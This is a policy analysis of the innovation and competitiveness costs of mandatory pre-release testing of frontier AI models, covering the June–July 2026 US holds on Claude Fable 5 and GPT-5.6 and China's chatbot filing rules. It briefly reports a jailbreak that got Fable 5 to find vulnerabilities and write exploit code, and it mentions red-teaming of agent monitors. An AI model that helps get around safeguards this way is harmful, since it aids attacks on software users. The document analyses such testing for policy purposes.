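# Innovation and international competitiveness costs of mandatory pre-release AI testing

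## What mandatory testing asks of developers and how it could cost them

A pre-release test of an AI model checks whether the model could help someone do serious harm, or do harm by itself, before the public can use it. The debate is about tests of frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The companies that build them already run such tests voluntarily. A testing mandate legally requires developers to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities before release, whether by the developer, an outside auditor or the government. Some mandates also impose a hold, a period when the developer can't release a finished model, or can release it only to approved users, while tests or a decision are pending. A law can require tests without imposing a hold, so the two need to be considered separately.

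Lawmakers also have to decide which models a mandate covers. They usually base this on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). They often add a revenue threshold to exempt small firms.

### What happens in a test

The developer tests a model first, then may let in outside testers. These include private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to test unreleased models from three more companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI already had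 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had run more than 40 evaluations. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to, and testers who see only the refusal learn little about what happens when someone gets around it.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would have testers look for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI's rival proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), has a similar list and adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fatima Faisal Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed OpenAI's proposal line by line. Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to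 measure loss of control or self-improving AI, so a duty to test for them would take effect before agreed tests exist.

How much a test can find depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three depths:

- Black-box: testers send the model questions and read the answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
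- Grey-box: they also get a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or they may train it further on their own data.
- White-box: they can inspect and alter everything inside.

A black-box tester can't try every possible question, so one who finds no dangerous ability may have asked the wrong questions. Deeper access to the model makes that mistake less likely, but it also gives outsiders more to leak or steal, so the developer has to pay for vetting and secured rooms.

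Time is the other constraint. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers usually get less. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list published by the blogger miclchen. An AI model compiled the list from developers' and testers' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. It covers only cases where someone disclosed the duration, and these may not be typical.

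| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues say that testers given three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems. They lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. A law that enforced the European figure would require giving testers about four weeks, compared with the one week that several of them got.

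Some newer assessments examine the company instead of one model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR placed a staff member at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Such visits take up staff time, but they don't have to coincide with a release, so they need not delay one.

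### Four grades of mandate

The mildest kind of rule requires developers to publish their own tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require this, and Illinois followed with a law signed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model, so it imposes no waiting period.

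The next step up is an outside audit. According to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois is the first state to require one, every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls work. A bad report can embarrass the company, and failing to commission an audit can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Companies can still release models without waiting for the audit. Audits can go much deeper. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out deliberate deception by the company. Costs rise with each level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

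Rules of the third grade, such as OpenAI's proposal, give the government access before release. Under that proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but it could not stop a release. If it missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the delay has a known maximum length. Khan observes that such a requirement is binding only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. An understaffed agency would miss the deadline, and the developer would have waited without getting a completed test.

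The strictest rule makes developers wait for permission to release a model. China has had such a rule for public chatbots since 2023, and some companies there waited several months for an answer (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Most U.S. proposals stop slightly short of this. Anthropic's framework would let an agency block further releases, or restrict models already in use, after specific failings such as an evaluator having too little time. One of its options would require the agency to go to court first. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block is milder than a duty to wait, because the developer can release the model if the regulator does nothing. The distinction can blur in practice. The executive order of June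 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing followed.

### The parts of the cost

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. A developer has to write a safety framework, hire an auditor and maintain a system for reporting serious incidents to Illinois within 72 hours, and much of that work is the same for a company with fifty employees as for one with five thousand. If it cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

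Other costs recur with every model. Staff have to prepare special versions for the testers, answer their questions and guard against leaks. Standard contracts and a permanent liaison officer would reduce these costs, but the definition of a new model probably affects them more. Developers update their models often, and if each update counted as a new release, the cost per model would multiply. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

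When mandatory testing delays a model's release, both the developer and its users lose out. The developer mostly loses sales, and it loses more if a rival releases in the meantime. If every rival faces the same delay, their relative positions change little, but users still wait. The delay may slow the developer's own research less, since companies increasingly use their best models internally, and a rule about public release does not by itself stop that.

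The delay an outside test causes depends heavily on when it starts. If it starts only after the developer finishes its own final tests, it delays release by its full length. If both start together, it delays release only by the time it runs beyond the developer's tests, if any. For example, suppose the outside test takes four weeks. A developer that needs six weeks for its own tests loses four weeks if the outside test starts afterward and none if both start together. A developer that needs one week loses four weeks or three, so overlap helps developers with short testing schedules least.

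Overlap is already common in voluntary testing. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. Under OpenAI's proposal, other testers would likewise be free to work before or alongside CAISI. But a model can change substantially in 20 business days, so the version outsiders tested may differ from the one released. Requiring tests of the final version would bring back the delay. A queue at the agency would too, because days spent waiting for an available evaluator also count towards E.

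Developers also face costs when they don't know whether or when the government will allow a release. A company can plan for a thirty-day wait by finishing earlier or booking its launch later, but if it doesn't know the length of the wait or the criteria for approval, it may leave computing capacity idle or put off signing customers. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem in June 2026. It had planned an open launch of its model GPT-5.6, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to announce the "bad news" that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get it at first. Sheehan writes that some firms in China looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. Such losses are easy to miss because a count of delayed models leaves out those that were never built.

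### Four claims about the damage

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome AI rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That claim is too general to check, but opponents of testing mandates also make four narrower claims, each with a prediction that can be checked.

One concern is that mandates fall hardest on small and open-source developers. Khan argues that audits and evaluations act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to enter the frontier tier, though she thinks the severity depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Large developers that ask for regulation are also suspected of trying to limit competition. When Anthropic's chief executive called for government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*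 (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance.

The open-source half concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy, as it could with a model kept on its own servers. The safeguards therefore have to be adequate at release, and testers have to consider how others might modify the model. Any rule that assumes the developer stays in control will fit such models badly. If the claim is right, after a mandate takes effect fewer new firms should enter than in comparable markets without one, companies should stop just below the threshold, or developers should stop publishing weights and cite the rule as their reason. The claim would fail if the mandate covered only firms for which the cost is trivial, or if new firms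 kept entering as before.

The second claim is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people, as distinct from its invention. OpenAI supports a mandate but warns that a badly designed one could discourage iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. To confirm that a hold slows diffusion, researchers would need to show that businesses in a place with a hold use AI less, or later, than similar businesses elsewhere, by a margin that the hold could explain. A list of late launches would not be enough. A month's wait may have no visible effect if most firms take a year to put a new model to work anyway, but a long hold on a tool that people adopt within days could.

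President Trump has made the China argument himself. He called off the signing of an earlier version of his executive order, which had a testing period of ninety days instead of thirty, and told reporters, "We're leading China." He did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. Sheehan answers that China largely caught up during four years in which it had the heaviest AI regulation in the world. The relevant measure is the capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests. For the China argument to hold, the American lead must shrink after a mandate begins, by an amount consistent with the delay, and chips, money and talent must not explain the change. Delaying release shortens the lead in released models almost by definition, but it affects the lead in the best models inside the laboratories only indirectly, through lost revenue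 or lost experience with users.

In the recent American debate, the closest thing to a named example of testing driving development abroad concerns building permits instead. Trump wrote in September 2026 that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because it found permitting too difficult in the United States, Solender reported. An actual example would be a laboratory, research team or training run that moved after a testing rule arrived, ideally with documents showing that the rule was the reason. There is some reason to doubt that many developers would move, since a rule covering any model offered in a market applies wherever the developer is based. A company can escape that kind of rule only by withholding the product, in which case users lose access even though no laboratory has moved. A rule that applies based on the developer's location gives it a much stronger reason to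 leave.

The main counterargument is that testing can increase the use of AI. Businesses hesitate to rely on a system they cannot check, and few can afford to check it themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible outside auditor would check it once for everybody. The audit would also give a cautious buyer evidence of reasonable care if something later went wrong, and give insurers the data they need to price the risk. Without audits, careful developers bear the expense of safety while careless ones make the same promises and spend less. Sheehan similarly thinks that rules for verifying companies' claims raise public confidence and adoption. This argument can also be checked. If it is right, hospitals, banks and government agencies should take up independently tested models sooner than equally capable untested ones, and insurers should charge less to cover them. If buyers ignore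 the audit reports, the developer will have spent money on testing without gaining their trust.

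## The US holds on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted who could use a new frontier model. Its first order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved companies at first. No law required either company to have its model tested, so neither case shows exactly what a testing mandate would do. But both show how customers responded when the best American models were unavailable, and the claims about diffusion and China depend on that response.

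### A voluntary order, then a recall

The government's worry began in April, when Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access through the program, Project Glasswing, according to Gordon's (2026) *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The White House then drafted its executive order, at first with the 90-day testing period. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the cancelled signing in May to pushback from industry, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. The 30-day version that Trump signed on June 2 was otherwise almost unchanged, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

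The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, but the public could get the model later still, because the order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage lasts. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to set up the framework, so it did not yet exist in June.

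On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 it received a directive from the Commerce Department under export-control law. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

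The Fable 5 hold was a recall, so its costs differ from those of a scheduled test. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had already helped attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total. A scheduled test has a start date and, ideally, a deadline, and customers can wait for it before building anything on the model. The recall came with a few hours' notice and no end date, and it interrupted people who were already using the product.

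A report by Amazon researchers triggered the hold on Fable 5. They had found a way around the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but the government's letter contained no technical details to weigh against them.

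The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests then went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the disruption to users therefore continued after the recall ended. This disruption came from the stricter safeguards, though, and a mandate could cause it even without a waiting period.

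### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI's case looks more like a hold. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer, or to start with only around 20 companies. The preview began on June 26. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a general release for July 9, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

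OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, so the delay was 13 days. The month of government previews seems to have caused little or no further delay because OpenAI was still doing its own testing.

A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the recall of a competitor's best model. The Center for American Progress argues that the recall was an implicit threat to all other companies, and OpenAI probably took it into account.

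### What the companies objected to

OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people defending computer networks. The company described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

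Anthropic objected to the standard of evidence. No developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over a single narrow one would, in Anthropic's view, essentially halt new releases across the industry. In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. The policy framework that Anthropic published that month gives some idea of what this would involve, including safeguards that the June 12 directive lacked. Under one of the framework's options, the agency could act only on a list of specific violations and never on its own assessment of risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get an expedited review in court.

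In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya saw a contradiction between Anthropic's promotion of these models as uniquely dangerous and its later argument that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. The two claims can be reconciled, at least in principle, because Anthropic's warnings were about what the model can do without safeguards, and its defense was that this jailbreak hadn't removed those safeguards. Still, after publicizing the danger, Anthropic had little reason to be surprised when officials reacted to a report of it.

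### Where the customers went

The best public record of what developers did comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can send work to hundreds of competing models. It measures usage in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, a blog analysis, calculated each vendor's weekly share of the tokens that customers sent. The last two rows of the table below total its figures for the Chinese companies.

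| Share of OpenRouter tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points between the week of the launch and the end of June. Over the same period Z.ai, a Chinese company that had just released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2, went from nothing to 6.7%. The blog concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's share, but its own table makes that doubtful. The other four Chinese companies together lost 8.5 points, far more than Anthropic did, so the Chinese total hardly changed.

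(The zeros for Z.ai are also misleading. They seem to leave out its older model GLM-5.1, which the post's daily figures put at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. Including it would add roughly one to three points to the Chinese total each week, and the total would still be roughly flat.)

The choice of starting week also matters, because launch week was Anthropic's peak. Measured from the week before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens a week because the whole marketplace was growing. If Anthropic had held its earlier share to the end of June, its traffic would have been about 9% to 18% higher, depending on which of the two weeks is the starting point. That is a reasonable ceiling for the OpenRouter traffic it lost because of the recall, but it assumes that nothing else changed, when much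 did.

Chinese models remained popular after Fable 5 came back. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models handled 63% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Later that month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another strong Chinese open-weight model. By then Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

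Business spending data, by contrast, do not suggest an exodus from the big American suppliers. Ramp, a company that handles corporate expenses, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points in July to 43.5%, the largest gain of any supplier, while OpenAI's rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. The share of businesses paying for platforms that serve open-weight models was 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saw no drop yet in spending on the big American companies. However, this measure would not detect a firm that kept its Anthropic account but moved half its work elsewhere.

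OpenRouter is a poor stand-in for the whole market. OpenAI accounted for 4.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in late June, while about 40% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI. Large companies mostly buy directly from the developer. Marketplace users like to shop around, so OpenRouter probably overstates how easily customers switch.

### Did the recall cause it?

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on June 30 that such limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage, including in foreign sales. The recall cannot explain most of the Chinese gains, however, because they came earlier. Chinese companies already had two-thirds of the traffic in the first week of June, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

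The daily figures are more informative and suggest that users were responding to a new Z.ai model rather than to the loss of Fable 5. A rush of users from Fable 5 should have raised Z.ai's traffic on June 13, but traffic fell that weekend and was still below its usual level on Monday, June 15, at 50 billion tokens. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, the two days on which, by the blog's dating, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and published its weights.

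Z.ai can't have trained that model in response to the recall either, since only a few days separated the two. Kimi K3 probably wasn't a response either, given how long it takes to build a frontier model. The recall did help Z.ai's marketing. The company told potential customers that frontier intelligence should not be subject to sudden withdrawal, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day, Gordon reports. Some developers probably tried GLM-5.2 because Fable 5 was missing, but the data can't distinguish them from those who would have tried it anyway.

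Price explains much of the longer trend. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Such comparisons can exaggerate the savings, because some cheap models use more tokens per task. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* cites a comparison in which GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. But according to eWeek, Lindy AI, an AI assistant startup, cut its running costs by 90% when it moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek, a saving that would attract customers even without the holds.

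Named companies that switched tend to cite cost or performance. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and its technology chief said companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models. The legal software firm Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 and said the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on complex legal tasks. Nolan mentions no customer that left because of the recall.

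Fable 5 was also a small product relative to its fame. Even after it returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, which most of its customers were using.

### Allies and the question of access

Foreign governments had a better reason to be upset, because the directive singled out their citizens. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. When the US government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, all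 the approved users were American.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that governments and companies would now explore models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the better Chinese developers. In South Korea, the founder of the startup Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses, which would have replaced one American supplier with another. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is hard to attribute to the recall, because two days after the directive Mishcon de Reya was already describing the fund as announced. Canada's finance minister had earlier called Mythos "the unknown unknown", expressing a worry about what the model could do that arguably supports more testing.

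Neither Chatham House nor Gordon names a government that dropped an American supplier over the recall. Some governments may have changed their plans without announcing it, and purchasing is slow enough that a decision made in June might not show up for a year or two. The evidence so far is mostly of people discussing alternatives and advisers recommending backups. Mishcon de Reya told British firms to map their dependence on American suppliers and prepare for a model to become unavailable at short notice.

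The damage to trust came from sorting users by nationality and doing so overnight. An ordinary testing mandate need not cause the same damage. If every customer waits the same 30 days, a bank in Toronto has no more reason to distrust American suppliers than a bank in Chicago does.

### What thirty days is worth

The recall and the preview were too short, and too hard to separate from other events, to show how a regular 30-day hold would affect the American lead, but the recent rate of progress gives a rough idea. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 30 days of progress is 14 × 30/365, or about 1.2 points.

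Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 on the same index, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The table compares waits of different lengths with the average and smallest gaps.

| Wait | ECI points | Share of the seven-month average | Share of the four-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview, 13 days | 0.5 | 6% | 11% |
| Fable 5 recall, 18 days | 0.7 | 8% | 15% |
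| Signed order, 30 days | 1.2 | 14% | 25% |
| Cancelled draft, 90 days | 3.5 | 42% | 74% |

A full 30-day hold would therefore use up about a seventh of the average lead, or a quarter of the lead at its narrowest, which is noticeable but not enough to put China ahead. Ninety days would have used up about three-sevenths of the average lead, or three-quarters at its narrowest, so on these numbers opponents of the first draft had a reasonable objection.

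A newer measure suggests that the lead is now near the low end. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. This gap is a fair proxy for the one between China and the United States because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. At a steady 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, but progress comes in jumps, so the two figures don't match perfectly. A 30-day hold therefore equals about a seventh of the current gap measured in points, or a quarter measured in months.

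Neither lag figure can show whether the June episodes narrowed the lead, because both are based mainly on models released before then. An effect of 1.2 points would also be hard to detect, since Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158 with a range of 155 to 166.

The calculation probably overstates the loss. It assumes the whole 30 days comes on top of a developer's own testing, when much of it could run at the same time. It also assumes Chinese developers face no such delays, though China has its own pre-launch tests. And it leaves out distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of doing this. A Chinese company can't distill a model it can't use, so delaying an American release might also slow some of the competition.

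### When a hold slows the next model

If every release is held for 30 days but the developer trains its next model during the hold, each release comes 30 days later than it would have, and the delay doesn't grow. But the delays add up if work on the next model has to stop during each hold. A company that released four frontier models a year, and lost 30 days of development to each, would fall 120 days behind in the first year and further behind in the second.

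Chatham House argues that restrictions applied just before release don't slow frontier development. This seems generally right, because developers can keep training a new model while officials examine the old one. A hold could still slow development in several ways.

The most obvious cost is lost revenue, because sales help pay for training. Fable 5 made up 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic. If that share held across the company's whole business, and nobody used another Claude model instead, 18 days without Fable 5 would have cost roughly 0.6% of a year's revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, made up 23% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI, so on the same assumptions a 13-day delay would have cost roughly 0.8%. That is around $400 million for a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The true losses must have been much smaller because older models were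 still on sale.

Testing appears to cost much less than that. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many situations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million. Staff time costs extra, and Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5 came out. But both companies chose to do this work, and most of it would have happened without government involvement.

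The effect of missing user data is harder to estimate. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, but around 20 companies will find fewer problems than millions of users would. A long hold delays any lessons the developer needs to train its next model. Investors may also react badly, because unpredictable government decisions make revenue harder to forecast and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

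A hold would affect research most if it restricted the developer's own staff, who use their best models to build the next ones. The June 12 directive partly did this by cutting off Anthropic's foreign employees, but the executive order's 30-day period does not restrict staff.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that by October 13 outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. That makes it difficult to say how many later releases the government delayed, and there is no public record of a delay if the developer doesn't disclose it.

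The longest delay announced since the summer was voluntary. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks to improve its safeguards, and longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he called such delays costly. Six weeks is longer than the 30 days in the executive order and equals about 1.6 ECI points of progress. A mandatory 30-day test run during those six weeks would not have delayed the release any further.

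Anthropic also went further than the executive order, in ways that could slow its research. It limited its own employees' use of the new model, and it plans to try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train future ones. Amodei would like the government to consider pauses in training too, arguing that they give companies a reason to build safer technology. Such a rule would deliberately delay the next model, and how much it reduced the American lead would depend heavily on whether Chinese developers also had to stop.

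## China's pre-launch tests for chatbots since 2023

Since August 2023, China has required companies to test their public chatbots and wait for an official decision before launch, and more than a thousand services have passed. This provides a much longer record of how holds affect an industry than the two American holds, which each lasted less than three weeks. However, Chinese officials test for different things than American officials do.

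The rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it in July 2023. Their first draft, in April, was far stricter and would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and model outputs were true and accurate, which no developer can do. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank where Sheehan works, scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version adopted many of the changes.

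### From training data to filing number

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. Its main numbers match those in an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the standards committee responsible for both.

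A developer first checks its training data. Before collecting anything, it samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and skips the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters what remains. To check the filtering, a person reviews at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96% of them must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

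The developer then tests the model with its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from subversion to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the others concern business secrets, copyright, privacy and reputation. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has a person check the answers, then repeats the process with software checking the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

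A model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so a separate test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of another set that includes acceptable questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

After that, the company applies to the government. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure:

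1. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office and submits it with its safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and user agreement.
2. It also hands over test accounts with and without its extra content filters, much as American developers give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model itself. If the model fails, the company fixes the problem and resubmits.
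4. The national regulator repeats the review and the technical evaluation. If the model passes, the company gets a filing number. If it fails, the company has to file again.

"Filing" works as a license for chatbots, although for recommendation algorithms it is only a notification, which companies have ten working days after launch to submit.

The testing itself doesn't look very expensive. For a text-only model, the main manual checks cover 4,000 pieces of training data and 1,600 answers, which one person could finish in under five weeks at two minutes each. Writing the questions, training the people who label data and making weekly updates to a list of at least 10,000 keywords would take more work, and much of that is a fixed compliance cost. But the total is still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. For most large developers, the wait probably cost more than the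 testing.

None of these tests measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. In 2024, TC260 told developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes the standards to the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

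The cost of testing in China is therefore a poor guide to the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities. A content test needs a list of questions and people to read the answers, while a serious test for biological weapons needs biologists and more time. China is a better guide to the cost of delay, because a company that waits four months loses about the same sales whatever officials are testing for.

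### Who can skip the wait

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university can train a model, study it and use it internally without filing. The measures set no compute threshold, so they can cover a small public chatbot but not a very large internal model.

On paper, the duty to file is narrower still, because it applies only to services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Officials seem to interpret this broadly. Three of the services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on users' phones.

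A tool that a bank runs only for its own staff is exempt. A model that a developer sells to other businesses through a programming interface is harder to classify, because those businesses may offer it to the public. If they do, and the model already has a filing number, they can use a simpler procedure called registration. They still submit documents and test accounts, but under the Guangzhou guide they don't need to submit the safety assessment report.

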